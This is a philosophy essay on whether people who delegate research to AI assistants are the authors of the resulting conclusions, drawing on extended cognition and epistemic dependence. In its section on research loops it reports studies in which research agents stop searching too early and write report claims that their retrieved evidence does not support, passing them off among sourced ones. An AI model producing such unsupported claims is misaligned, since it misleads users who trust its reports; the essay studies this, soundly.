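# Who is the author of a conclusion when the thinking is delegated to AI

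## What it means to be the author of a conclusion

An AI research assistant is a system that searches, reads and reasons on request and returns an answer or a report, usually with its sources. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer one. People who use one hand over part of their epistemic work, the activities by which anyone reaches a conclusion: searching, selecting, weighing evidence, inferring and checking. They may then state the result as their own view. Whether it is their own, and in what sense, is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and belief. Philosophers developed many of the relevant ideas long before anyone could delegate thinking to AI.

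To believe something is to take it to be true. A belief is justified when the believer has good grounds for it, such as evidence, a sound argument or the word of a reliable source. Knowledge is, roughly, a true belief justified well enough that its truth is not a matter of luck. An analyst who guesses that later school start times raise grades, and happens to be right, has a true belief but not knowledge. Philosophers still argue over the exact definition, but this rough one is enough here. A conclusion is a belief or claim that someone arrives at from reasons.

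### Writers, copyright holders and authors

In *Authorship and the Politics and Ethics of LLM Watermarks*, Räz (2024) defines the author of a text as the entity that produced its relevant aspects without merely reproducing them, where relevance depends on the kind of text and the context. Räz rejects the simpler definition of the author as whoever writes the text down, because Dostoevsky dictated some of his novels and is still their author, and copying out the Bible doesn't make anyone its author. Räz deliberately leaves mental abilities out of the definition so that it can cover large language models, the text-generating programs on which AI research assistants run. A program can therefore be the author of a paragraph in this sense without holding any view on the paragraph's subject.

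Copyright is a legal right over the copying and distribution of a text, and its holder can sell it. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) treats copyright and authorship as separate norms and notes that publishers typically take over at least some of a creator's rights. A publisher may therefore own the wording of an economics paper even though nobody who works there has an opinion on its result. Copyright protects wording but not ideas, so no one can own the claim that later school start times raise grades. Copyright law's requirement of a human author, like similar journal rules, concerns who may claim a text.

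The author of a conclusion is the person to whom it belongs as a piece of thinking. A hundred writers can put the same conclusion into a hundred texts, and a person can reach one without writing anything. "Author" in this sense covers four different relations to a conclusion:

- Origination is having produced the idea or argument that leads to the conclusion.
- Grasp of reasons is understanding why the conclusion follows, well enough to explain and defend it.
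- Endorsement is accepting the conclusion as one's own view, or asserting it to others.
- Answerability is being the one whom others can fairly ask to justify the conclusion, and who must respond.

When someone thinks a question through alone and publishes the answer, all four apply to the same person, so there is little reason to distinguish them.

### How the four come apart

When a politician delivers a ghostwritten speech in favour of lower fuel taxes, the speechwriter has found the argument and the politician endorses its conclusion by saying it. The speechwriter may understand the reasons better than the politician does and still vote the other way. Even endorsement can involve public assertion without belief, since the politician may not believe the conclusion. Räz describes ghostwriters as giving up the credit to whoever signs. The person who signs is usually answerable too, so journalists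 who doubt the figures will question the politician.

A student can correctly write out the standard proof that there are infinitely many primes and still be unable to say why it multiplies primes together and adds one. The student is justified in believing the theorem because the teacher and the textbook are reliable on this point, so by the rough definition the student knows it. The student also endorses the theorem, but doesn't grasp the reasons for it and isn't answerable for it. If the proof had a flaw, people would take it up with the textbook's author.

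Professional mathematicians have recently been in something like the student's position. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released about seventeen million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. The next day, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis. In *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, Hadari and Koberda (2026) ask what mathematicians had acquired at that moment. Mathematicians could publicly explain their grounds for accepting the theorem, but they still had to explain why the argument works and which of its ideas matter.

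Hadari and Koberda also argue that a mathematical paper used to be evidence that its author understood the contents, and that AI has undermined this presumption. The presumption was never fully reliable, since some human authors have always got their results by careful mechanical manipulation with little idea of what they meant. Today someone can also study an AI-generated proof until they understand it thoroughly. But a correct proof is now much weaker evidence that the person who submits it understands it.

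The third old example is a judge's law clerk, who often drafts the opinion that the judge will sign. Suppose the judge skims the draft, agrees with the outcome and signs. The clerk originated the argument and understands it in detail, while the judge endorses it and is answerable for it. *Who Acts, Who Knows, Who Answers?* (2026), a study of how researchers write about AI in higher education, lists what being answerable involves, including an audience with a claim to a justification, a standard for judging that justification, and some consequence if none is given. For the judge, these are the parties, the law and the prospect of reversal on appeal. None of them applies to the clerk, at least in relation to the public, even though the clerk did most of the thinking.

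*What Makes Creation Human?* (2026) treats authorship as this position, that of someone able to defend a work, reply to challenges, revise or retract it and bear the consequences. A judge who skimmed the draft holds the position but is not well equipped for it, because the judge lacks what Mirończuk's *When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) calls authorial warrant, the capacity to understand, justify and defend a particular claim.

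### From question to report

A judge can at least ask the clerk which precedents the draft leaves out. The user of an AI research assistant may not be able to find out what it left out, depending on how the product works.

Authorship of a conclusion starts with the question. According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the user describes the outcome she wants and can limit the search to particular websites or files. ChatGPT may ask clarifying questions, and it proposes a research plan that she can edit. Google's developer guide, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes a similar plan review, but the developer has to switch it on. Even a plan that the user approves leaves much undecided. The model can decide, without telling her, whether "grades" means course marks or test scores, and whether "later" means twenty minutes or two hours.

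The model then works in a loop, which Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, reduce to three actions: search, fetch and stop. To search, the model writes a query and gets back a ranked list of titles, addresses and short excerpts. To fetch, it opens one page and reads the text. It chooses each action based on everything it has gathered so far. Google estimates about 80 queries for a typical task and up to 160 in its more thorough version. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* describes Claude as "determining exactly what to investigate next". The user does not approve the queries one by one, and a study that the model skipped after reading only the excerpt may not appear in the report.

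Some products divide the loop among several models. Anthropic describes such a system in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his weblog. A lead agent plans the research and creates other agents, which search in parallel and condense their findings before passing them back. The condensed findings can omit a caveat on page nine of a paper, so that it doesn't reach the lead agent.

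The choice of what to open matters, and the order of search results can influence it. In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two small open models 200 questions from medical reviews, with a fixed pool of candidate studies for each question and 3,169 studies in all. Each study had a score from −1 to +1 for which side it supported and how strongly. The models searched for four rounds. The researchers varied only the order of the search results, putting supporting studies first in one condition and opposing studies first in the other. This shifted the average score of the studies the models opened by about 0.24.

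Suppose there are sixteen equally good studies of school start times, eight that found higher grades (+1) and eight that found lower ones (−1), so the average is zero. If an assistant finds favourable studies first, searches for more like them and stops after four, its sample averages +1. It can still summarise and cite those four accurately. Xiao and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the report alone whether a slant came from the ranking, the choice of pages or the decision to stop. Commercial assistants read far more than four documents, so the shift may well be smaller for them, but the user has no easy way to find out.

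The model also decides when to stop searching. Google lets the agent decide how much to read for each question, within a one-hour limit. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the errors in other models' logs. On a hundred multi-step search questions, it found that GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, had made strategy errors on 81, including stopping too early on 75. Yet 41 of the answers were correct, so at least 22 correct answers came from searches that GPT-5 had faulted, and nobody could have identified them from the answers alone. Today's leading models are much stronger, so these rates will not carry over to them, but a correct answer from any model still doesn't show how good the search was.

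In the last step, writing the report, the model chooses which of two conflicting studies to rely on and what to do where the evidence has a gap. Yu and colleagues also tested two report-writing systems on a hundred tasks each. Claims that the retrieved evidence didn't support appeared in 25 reports from the system built on GPT-5 and in 80 from the one built on Step-3.5-Flash. Such a claim can look just like the well-sourced ones around it.

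OpenAI gives users live progress, source links, a list of sources used and an activity history, and lets them interrupt the research to redirect it. These features help users check what is in the report, but they help much less with what is missing. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025), a study of nearly 14,000 conversations with search-enabled models, measures the gap between the relevant pages a model visited and the pages it cited to the user. It also warns that the logs may be incomplete because some vendors seem to trim them.

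### One analyst, four ways of asking

An analyst in a school district asks an AI research assistant whether later school start times raise grades. In each of four cases, she ends by writing the same sentence, "Later start times raise grades," in a memo to her director.

In case A, the assistant finds the papers, and she reads them, weighs a large study against a small one and makes up her mind. Her grasp of the reasons, her endorsement and her answerability all look secure. Only her origination of the conclusion is in doubt, because the assistant did the search. If unfavourable studies never reached her, something other than her own weighing helped to produce the conclusion.

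In case B, the assistant drafts the argument and the analyst checks and amends every step. Origination is much more plainly in doubt, since the line of reasoning came from the assistant, although some of the repairs are hers. Her grasp of reasons is also in doubt, but less so. She may have seen only that each step follows, or she may also have seen why the whole argument holds together. Similarly, if a computer checked every step of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians might still have to work out why the argument succeeds.

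In case C, the analyst reads the assistant's summary and adopts its conclusion. Nobody would say she originated it. The doubt is whether she grasps the reasons for it, and therefore whether she can answer for it. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the word "epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that the user seems to have an answer without having judged it. The analyst can repeat the summary's reasons, much as the student can repeat the proof. Her director will rightly question her about the memo, and after the first one or two questions she may only be able to say that the assistant found it.

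In case D, she tentatively believed that start times make no difference to grades, and the assistant reversed that view. Origination is in doubt again, and so is endorsement, which looked safe in the other cases. Perhaps she saw a better argument and changed her mind. People persuade one another all the time, and nobody concludes that the new view belongs to the persuader. Or perhaps she gave way because the reply was long, fluent and confidently worded, and her own view was only tentative. The memo would be the same either way, and she might not be able to say which had happened.

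## Extended cognition: when a tool counts as part of the thinker

If the analyst had worked out the effect of later start times with pencil and paper, the conclusion would clearly be hers alone. Extended cognition is the thesis that things outside the body can be parts of a person's thinking, not only aids to it. If an AI research assistant can be such a part, then the searching and weighing it did were the analyst's own, and she is the only author of the conclusion.

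Clark and Chalmers (1998) gave the best-known defence of extended cognition in *The extended mind*. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates two claims in their argument, first that processes outside the brain can be part of a person's thinking, and second that a particular belief can lie outside the brain. She regards the second as more contentious. The first claim fits an AI research assistant better than the second does.

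### Tetris and the parity principle

In the computer game Tetris, the player has to fit falling shapes into slots. She can rotate a shape in her imagination or press a button that rotates it on the screen. Clark and Chalmers cite a study by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, in which a 90-degree turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination and about 300 on the screen, including 200 to select the button. Kirsh and Maglio also found that players often rotate a shape before they know whether it fits, in order to find out.

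Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the computer does. They think the implant's work would clearly be part of her thinking. The button does the same work from outside the skull, and excluding it for that reason would assume what is in dispute. Philosophers now call the resulting rule the parity principle. Under this rule, something in the world is part of the thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

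The assistant qualifies more easily than the button under this rule, because anyone would call it thinking if a person compared studies, spotted a flaw in one and drew a conclusion from the rest in their head.

But Clark and Chalmers also say that the person and the outside thing must form a coupled system, in which each affects the other, both help to cause what the person does, and performance drops if the outside thing is removed. A Tetris player presses the button, looks and presses again, all within a second or so. In case C, the analyst sends a question and reads a report that may arrive an hour later, and nothing she thinks in the meantime affects it. The coupling is much closer in case B, at least if she sends back corrections and the assistant revises the draft. The argument from Tetris is therefore weakest in case C, where she delegates the most.

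### Otto's notebook

In the example for beliefs, two people want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this before she recalled it, just as people hold most of their beliefs without thinking about them. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the address in the notebook and walks to 53rd Street.

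Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto, like Inga, believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for her. One could object that he believed only that the notebook contained the address. They reply that this adds a needless step to every explanation of what Otto does, just as it would be needless to explain Inga's walk by her beliefs about her own memory.

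They pick out four features that make the case a clear one:

- Constancy: where the notebook would be relevant, Otto rarely acts without consulting it.
- Availability: he can get at the information directly and without difficulty.
- Automatic endorsement: he accepts the information as soon as he retrieves it.
- Past endorsement: he consciously accepted it at some earlier time, and it is in the notebook because he did.

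Clark and Chalmers call it "arguable" whether belief requires past endorsement, since people can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. They are confident that the other three features matter. They don't expect the list to decide every case, and they think the word "belief" applies less well when fewer of the features are present.

The extended mind thesis appeals to anyone who wants to say that a conclusion reached with AI belongs to the user, because nobody would name the notebook as co-author of Otto's belief. But the example is about where Otto keeps a belief, while who originated it depends on how someone arrived at it. Suppose a friend found the museum's address and told Otto, who wrote it down. Otto now has the belief in every sense that Clark and Chalmers care about, but the friend is still the one who found the address.

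### The assistant and the four conditions

Whether an assistant meets the constancy condition depends on the user. Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he consulted a guidebook as a one-off, and an analyst who asks an assistant one question for one memo is in a similar position. *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who comes closer to meeting the condition. She always has her navigation app on, doesn't question it while things go well and could hardly find her way without it. The paper uses her as an example of someone with an AI extender, Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term for an AI device that works as part of its user's thinking and gives her a new mental capability. An analyst who had put every question to the same research assistant for three years might be a similar case.

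Availability depends partly on how easily the user can understand what she gets. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, call this informational transparency and find that chatbots mostly have it. They also point out that users can't see which data a model learned from or why it gave one answer and not another. They were writing about the chatbots of 2023, and current AI research assistants at least link to their sources. Even so, the analyst has much easier access to the answer than to the selection behind it.

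The notebook example does not fit the way the analyst first gets a conclusion, because new material fails the past-endorsement condition. When the assistant reports that later start times raise grades, she has never accepted this before, and in case D she had tentatively believed something else. But if she accepts the report, files it and looks it up next month, the filed report is much like Otto's notebook. So is an assistant that stores her earlier conclusions and brings them up when they are relevant.

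Clark and Chalmers leave room to drop past endorsement as a criterion. I think most readers of the Otto example would agree that a defender of extended AI should keep it, because Otto's past endorsement of his notebook's entries makes it reasonable for him to endorse them automatically now.

He can accept the address automatically because he already considered it when he wrote it down. If the analyst accepts new conclusions just as automatically, no person has considered them. Critics of AI use call this habit overreliance.

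In *AI as Part of Self*, Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) argue that designers should treat AI as a functional component of the user's own cognition. But they warn against "cognitive surrender", the unreflective handing over of epistemic authority to a machine. To prevent it, they would leave goals and value judgements to the human and require the AI to provide justifications, signals of uncertainty and a variety of sources. That seems sensible, but it is very different from how Otto uses his notebook, which he reads without asking for justification.

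The four conditions make more sense as a test of whether stored information already works as a belief than as a test of who owns a conclusion. In cases A and B, the analyst checks what she gets, so she doesn't endorse it automatically, and by the notebook standard the assistant is not part of her mind. It comes closest to being part of her mind in case C, where she adopts the summary as it stands. As a test of ownership, the conditions would therefore imply that a careful reader owns less than a careless one, yet the conclusion seems more the analyst's own in A and B.

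### Clark on generative AI

Clark still holds the thesis and applies it to AI. In an interview that Stephen Downes quotes on his website, he says that outside information counts as part of the extended mind if it is "properly integrated" with what the biological core knows. He expects people to get used to this as they extend their minds with more personalised AI. Some epistemologists also make integration a condition for credit. An assistant that has kept someone's notes and conclusions for years is a better candidate for being part of that person's mind than one that reads forty unfamiliar papers on request.

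New Scientist reports that Clark regards extending the mind in this way as neither good nor bad in itself. But he accepts that "offloading begets offloading", and he worries that people who rely on generative AI and other online services become vulnerable if those services are unavailable.

Clark's earlier work kept the person at the centre. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes a 2008 passage in which he writes that the organism "remains the core and currently the most active element". He was prudent to include "currently", because an analyst who is at lunch while an AI research assistant works through eighty queries is not the most active element. She may still be the core, since she asked the question and will use the answer.

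*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) examines whether a language model can itself have an extended mind. The three connected a GPT-3.5 model to a database of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, and called the result Digital Andy. When a user asks a question, an app searches the database and puts the most relevant passages into the model's prompt. They conclude that Digital Andy is not an extended system because the app triggers the search, whereas Otto looks things up himself. They add that newer models, which can start a search on their own, may avoid this problem, but say in a footnote that they disagree about how much it matters.

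That verdict concerns one AI system and its database, but one of their examples also applies to people who use AI. In it, someone called George looks things up for Otto. Smart and colleagues think that Otto might still count as having an extended mind if George acts on his request or anticipates what he needs. The analyst's assistant also acts on her request, so she passes a test that Digital Andy fails. But the assistant then does much more than fetch an address, because it decides what to look for and when to stop.

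### Coupling and constitution

The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who accuse Clark and Chalmers of inferring that an object is part of the thinking from the fact that it is coupled to a thinker. They joke that, for Clark, a pencil thinks that two and two make four because it is coupled to a mathematician. Coupling doesn't generally make one thing part of another. A heater warms a room, and the room's temperature switches the heater on and off, but the room is not part of the heater.

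Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that the pencil can still be part of a larger system that thinks if it does the right job within it. This answers the joke but doesn't specify which jobs are the right ones. Adams and Aizawa hold that real thinking involves states with a meaning of their own, whereas marks in a notebook have meaning only because people agree on how to read them. Clark answers that people also think with mental images whose meaning is conventional, such as overlapping circles for sets.

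A language model seems to be like the notebook in this respect. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) argues that the model's text gets its meaning from the training data, which got its meaning from the people who wrote it. If Adams and Aizawa are right, then, the assistant's work is not thinking, so it can't be part of the analyst's thinking.

The main alternative is embedded cognition. *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* explains that extended-mind theorists hold that some of what we call the environment is literally part of the mind, while embedded-cognition theorists deny this. On the embedded view, tools can still have a large causal influence on how someone thinks.

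The choice between these views may matter less for authorship than one would expect. Telakivi and colleagues say that an analysis of mechanisms can't settle it alone, because we can often describe the same device as either a cause of the thinking or a part of it. They also cite Clowes, Smart and Heersmink's observation that the biggest questions about responsibility, autonomy and manipulation are the same under both descriptions. Whether the assistant is part of the analyst or only an influence on her, her director will want to know whether she can explain the memo's conclusion and whether she would have noticed a bad one.

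### How far a mind could spread

Clark and Chalmers themselves raise the worry that if a notebook can be part of a mind, a library might be too. They ask whether someone's cognitive state might be spread across the Internet, and whether a person believes the contents of a page before reading it. They use the four features to limit the thesis. In 1998 they judged that the Internet was "likely to fail on multiple counts", unless the user was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting.

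Many people now fit that description, so the conditions of constancy, availability and automatic endorsement no longer exclude much. Requiring past endorsement would still exclude almost everything a person hasn't read, but Clark and Chalmers left open whether that condition is necessary.

AI makes the problem worse, because an assistant can produce answers that nobody has yet written down. Suppose the analyst always consults it and always accepts the result. If the thesis did not require past endorsement, she would already believe today whatever answer she will get tomorrow about school lunches or Portuguese tax law. It is also unclear what that belief would be, since the answer may depend on how she words the question or on the order of the search results. Otto's address, by contrast, is already written in his notebook before he looks. A defender of the thesis therefore has a good reason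 to keep the requirement, which leaves new output outside the analyst's mind until she has considered it.

### An assistant with its own line of reasoning

Unlike a notebook, an AI assistant draws inferences. It may drop one explanation halfway through its search and pursue another without the analyst ever knowing, so it looks more like a second thinker than like part of the first. Clark and Chalmers partly answer this by pointing out that much of what happens in a brain, such as retrieving memories and processing language, also happens outside awareness, and nobody treats it as someone else's thinking.

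"The Extended Mind" allows that a person's beliefs might lie partly in other people, such as a spouse, a secretary or a collaborator. This weakens the argument for a single author. If a collaborator works something out, she did that thinking, however closely her partner relies on her. If minds can extend into other thinkers, then an AI assistant could be part of an analyst's extended mind without making the analyst the only author.

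Hernández-Orallo and Vold write A[E] for the extended agent formed by a person A and an extender E, and A+E for the collective formed by a person and an independent partner. A[E] is a single agent, so the conclusion can belong to it. Telakivi and colleagues adopt this distinction and explain that it depends on whether E is autonomous.

Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models are not autonomous agents. In their account, an agent must produce and maintain itself as something distinct from its surroundings, have norms that come from its own need to keep going, and be the source of its interactions with its environment. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions because it builds its own membrane, sugar is good for it as food, and it does the swimming. A language model fails the first two because it depends on people to keep it running and its goals come from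 training and instructions. They say it partly meets the third. It reacts to a prompt, but more of the activity starts with the model once it feeds its output back into itself and uses tools. Current AI research assistants run long search loops, so more of their activity starts with the model than it did in the systems of 2024.

If this account is right, the assistant is not a partner in a collective. But the reasoning still may not be the analyst's, because a system with no goals of its own can still have produced the argument she adopts in case C.

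The assistant's maker can also change it. Clark and Chalmers point out that a surgeon could tamper with Inga's brain, just as someone could tamper with Otto's notebook, and the mere possibility takes no belief away from either of them. But companies routinely change their commercial AI products. Otto normally writes his own notebook, while few organisations, as Barandiaran and Almendros stress, have the resources to choose the training data, the standards for human feedback, the written principles and the interface of a widely used model.

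One can accept all this and still hold that a tool can be part of the thinker. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes have the same moral significance as interfering with the person. If so, a company that quietly alters an assistant the analyst depends on would be doing something close to altering her mind, and she would have a serious complaint. She would also have to admit that a product team helped form what she calls her own judgement.

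Telakivi and colleagues raise a further difficulty with two invented users. Riku can't read other people's emotions until he wears a smart helmet that detects them. Reko lets an app plan his days until he no longer feels in charge of his decisions. Although both cases involve a person plus a device, most of us would readily count the helmet as part of Riku but see Reko as a person whom the app obstructs. Telakivi and colleagues propose identifying the agent first, then counting as parts of the agent whatever capacities make him an agent.

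On that proposal, we have to judge whether the thinker is in control before we can say what counts as part of her, so we can't use what counts as part of her to prove that she is in control. In case D, we don't know whether the assistant worked like Riku's helmet or like Reko's app.

### Cognitive artifacts and midtended thinking

Heersmink and colleagues make the weaker claim that language models are cognitive artifacts, objects that contribute to a mental task such as remembering, calculating or looking for information. Online calendars and search engines are other examples. Something can be a cognitive artifact whether or not it is part of its user's mind, so this view is compatible with extended cognition but doesn't depend on it.

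Old and new artifacts can still differ greatly within this classification. A person using a word processor writes the text herself and the program helps her edit it, whereas a chatbot generates the whole text from her instruction. Heersmink and colleagues describe this as a shift of computational agency from the human to the artifact. They treat the resulting beliefs as a kind of instrumental belief, like a belief about the temperature formed by reading a thermometer. This describes case C more naturally than the comparison with Otto's notebook does. But the assistant, unlike a thermometer, also supplies an argument, and the analyst may mistake that argument for her own grasp of the reasons.

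Heersmink and colleagues also discuss tools so familiar that the user stops noticing them, as a carpenter stops noticing a hammer. They warn that a smooth conversation with an AI can lead users to trust answers that don't deserve it. To a believer in extended cognition, the same smoothness can look like a sign that the tool has become part of the person. *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* (Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias, 2025) argues from the perspective of extended cognition that generative AI risks reducing students' own mental activity by substituting for it.

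Barandiaran and Almendros think that in some uses, AI is neither a tool nor a partner. They call these uses "midtended" because they fall between a person's own intention and an outside extension. Their main example is a writing program that draws on the writer's earlier text to complete her sentences. It proposes words she may have been about to write, and she accepts them as what she meant. A person using a notebook or a pencil is much more complex than the tool and does the organising, but this is not obviously true of a person using the writing program. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024), a fuller account by Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo, considers how such uses may affect authenticity and who gains power from them.

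Case B can come close to this. If the analyst and the assistant revise the draft together, sentence by sentence, she may recognise a step as exactly what she thinks, though she didn't come up with it. By the end, she may not be able to say which steps she came up with and which she only recognised.

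## Epistemic dependence: believing on reasons that someone else holds

If the assistant is not part of the analyst's mind, then in case C she believes its conclusion for reasons that she does not hold. Believing something for reasons that someone else holds is called epistemic dependence, and nearly everyone does it. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine how he would get the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to get it for all of them.

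### Good reasons without evidence

Suppose a cardiologist tells a patient that his irregular heartbeat is harmless. By evidence, Hardwig means anything that helps to establish that a claim is true, including sound arguments. Applied to this case, his argument has four steps:

1. The cardiologist has evidence that the heartbeat is harmless, and the patient does not.
2. The patient has good reasons to believe that the cardiologist has good reasons, because he has evidence that she trained for years and ran the necessary tests.
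3. Someone who has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim thereby has good reasons to believe the claim.
4. So the patient's belief is rational, even though he has no evidence for it.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Hardwig defends it by describing what would follow if it were false. People in any complex society collectively know far more than one person could ever check. If only first-hand evidence made a belief rational, a very large share of their beliefs would be irrational, and they would become less rational as their society learned more. He thinks the step holds even when the layperson could not carry out the inquiry, judge its quality or understand its result. Hardwig struggled with freshman calculus and can't read the books that support relativity physics, but he considers himself rational to believe that the physics is correct.

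Hardwig gives two arguments for the odd claim that the patient has no evidence at all. First, the medical case for "harmless" gets no stronger when the patient learns that the cardiologist has made it. Second, a chain of people relying on one another's word must end with someone who has the evidence, because nobody can establish a truth just by finding out what other people believe.

*Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this part of the argument and counts the layperson's reasons for trusting the expert as evidence too. That seems right, since a patient who has no idea whether his heartbeat is harmless should think it more likely to be harmless after a good cardiologist says it is. Hardwig foresaw the objection and replied that most of his other points still hold as long as the layperson's reasons depend on the expert's. They do, because the patient's reasons would be very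 weak if the cardiologist had none.

Hardwig then concludes that a layperson should generally defer to an expert instead of making up his own mind, though he expects many philosophers to dislike this. A patient who reads up on heart rhythms and overrules his cardiologist will usually end up with a worse belief, even though Kant made thinking for oneself a basic rule for avoiding error. The patient can raise an objection, but only someone with the cardiologist's training can judge whether it is a good one. He can ask another doctor about her, but then he depends on that doctor too. He may refuse to defer if he has reason to think that she is lying, biased or covering for a colleague, and he should suspend judgement, if he can, when the best experts disagree. If Hardwig is right, adopting someone else's conclusion, as the analyst does in case C, is not a fault in itself.

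### Ninety-nine physicists

Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper, with 99 authors, on a measurement of how often high-energy light produces charmed particles, a short-lived kind of matter. William Bugg, one of the 99, told Hardwig that building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more. The physicists then split into five regional groups, looked through more than two million pictures, made measurements on 300,000 events and isolated 47 that involved charmed particles. One group spent about 60 person-years on a third of the data. If the others worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took around 280 person-years, or seven forty-year careers.

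Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the article. They were all experimentalists, so none of them could have made the changes to physical theory that the result might require. A few people wrote the draft, but Hardwig warns against assuming that they completely understood the experiment.

He reduces such cases to a pattern with five people. He labels them with letters, but the pattern is easier to follow with names and an invented example about school start times:

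- Ann knows that a certain sleep tracker is accurate.
- Bob knows that longer sleep raises grades.
- Carol knows that Ann knows this about the tracker. She also knows that, if the tracker is accurate, later start times make pupils sleep longer.
- Dan knows that Bob and Carol know their results, and that the two results together imply that later start times raise grades.
- Eve knows that Dan knows that later start times raise grades.

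Nobody here has all the evidence. Dan has never tested a tracker, and Eve has only Dan's word. If that means none of them knows that later start times raise grades, then much of modern science is not knowledge either, a conclusion Hardwig finds unattractive. Otherwise, either Dan and Eve can know it without having the evidence, or only the community of all five knows it, and Dan may say "we know" but not "I know". Hardwig suspects that people will find group knowledge easier to accept, because it preserves the old idea that a knower must understand a claim and have the evidence for it, even though it means that a knower is not always an individual.

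Pritchard (2022), in *Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, separates knowledge that belongs irreducibly to a group from two weaker kinds, in which an individual knows something with other people's help or through a thinking process that includes theirs. On his account, anyone who says that only the group knows has to show that neither weaker description fits. One of them seems to fit Dan, since he drew the final inference himself and had good reasons to rely on Bob and Carol. It is less clear that a physicist who helped to build one detector, and never saw the analysis, individually knows what the paper reports.

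In a 1991 article, "The Role of Trust in Knowledge", Hardwig argued that knowledge of this kind rests on the character of colleagues. On this view, as Rolin describes it in *Trust in Science*, a scientist who relies on a colleague's good reasons has to trust both her competence and her honesty. Honesty matters even when the claim is true, as in a case that Habgood-Coote, in *What's the Point of Authors?*, takes from Hardwig's article. A researcher invents data for a true claim, hoping that others will replicate it. Colleagues who trusted her would believe something true, but they would ultimately be relying on someone who had no evidence for it. Ratti (2018), in *Epistemic Trust*, holds senior co-authors responsible when they have blindly trusted someone dishonest, and wants scientists to assess their peers' moral and epistemic character as well as they can.

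### When nobody can vouch for the whole

The charm experiment at least had a team that met to argue over how to analyse the data. Kukla (2012), in *Author TBD*, argues that the decentralised, interdisciplinary research that medicine treats as its gold standard is "in an important sense unauthored". Kukla calls such research radically collaborative, and developed the idea with Eric Winsberg and Bryce Huebner in a 2014 article and later work. In Habgood-Coote's summary, the research is highly specialised and spread across many people and institutions, and nobody has a central view from which to put the parts together. Kukla, Winsberg and Huebner give multi-site medical trials, high-energy physics and climate modelling as examples.

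Research can employ many people without being radically collaborative. Gaspard de Prony employed political refugees and unemployed hairdressers to compute mathematical tables by repeated addition and subtraction. Huebner, Kukla and Winsberg regard the tables as single-authored in effect, because Prony controlled the method and could defend or correct the results.

In a radically collaborative trial, nobody is in Prony's position. According to *Responsibility is not required for authorship*, no one understands both what the trial's report contributes overall and how each component supports it, and no one can verify that the team collected and analysed all the data properly. Some sciences also use models whose development nobody can now reconstruct, so nobody can fully answer for the results. The paper argues from such cases that an author need not be responsible, which bears on whether an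 AI could be a co-author.

Habgood-Coote thinks Kukla, Winsberg and Huebner are half right. In his view, nobody can defend the whole of such a paper, but everyone who worked on it deserves credit. A 2015 paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors, some of whom had died and many of whom had not read it. He describes four standards that a group might have to meet before it asserts a set of claims: every member knows all the claims, one member knows them all, at least one member knows each claim, or the group knows them collectively. Among Hardwig's physicists, at least one person plausibly knew each claim, but a radically collaborative paper may meet only the collective standard, if any.

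*Creating a responsible authorship culture in science* accepts that it is often unrealistic to hold every author accountable for all the work. It asks instead that at least some authors make sure someone investigates and resolves any question about accuracy. An author can do that without understanding the part in question.

Full sole authorship was therefore already rare in research before AI. It requires one person to originate a conclusion, grasp all the reasons for it, endorse it and be able to answer for it. Even a scientist who works alone uses instruments and cites results that she hasn't checked. We can't hold the analyst to a standard that physicists don't meet, so the complaint against case C must be about something other than dependence.

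### Where the chain ends when an AI does the work

Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol have published their results, but there is no Dan, and no person has put Bob's finding together with Carol's. The analyst's assistant reads the papers, combines their findings and reports that later start times raise grades.

Each finding can still be traced back to people. The analyst could write to Bob and ask how he ruled out other causes. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2025) studies how epistemic warrant, roughly what makes a belief justified, is spread across human collectives. An assistant that cites its sources accurately helps the analyst reach the people in such a collective. But neither Bob nor Carol made the inference that joins the two findings, and either might reject it, for instance because Bob studied university students and Carol studied twelve-year-olds.

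The analyst could follow the inference in this small example as soon as she read it. A real report may depend on a judgement that six unfavourable studies had worse data than two favourable ones, and there may be no one she can contact who has made that judgement. If the assistant states a finding from its training without citing a source, she may not be able to trace even that finding to the people who made it.

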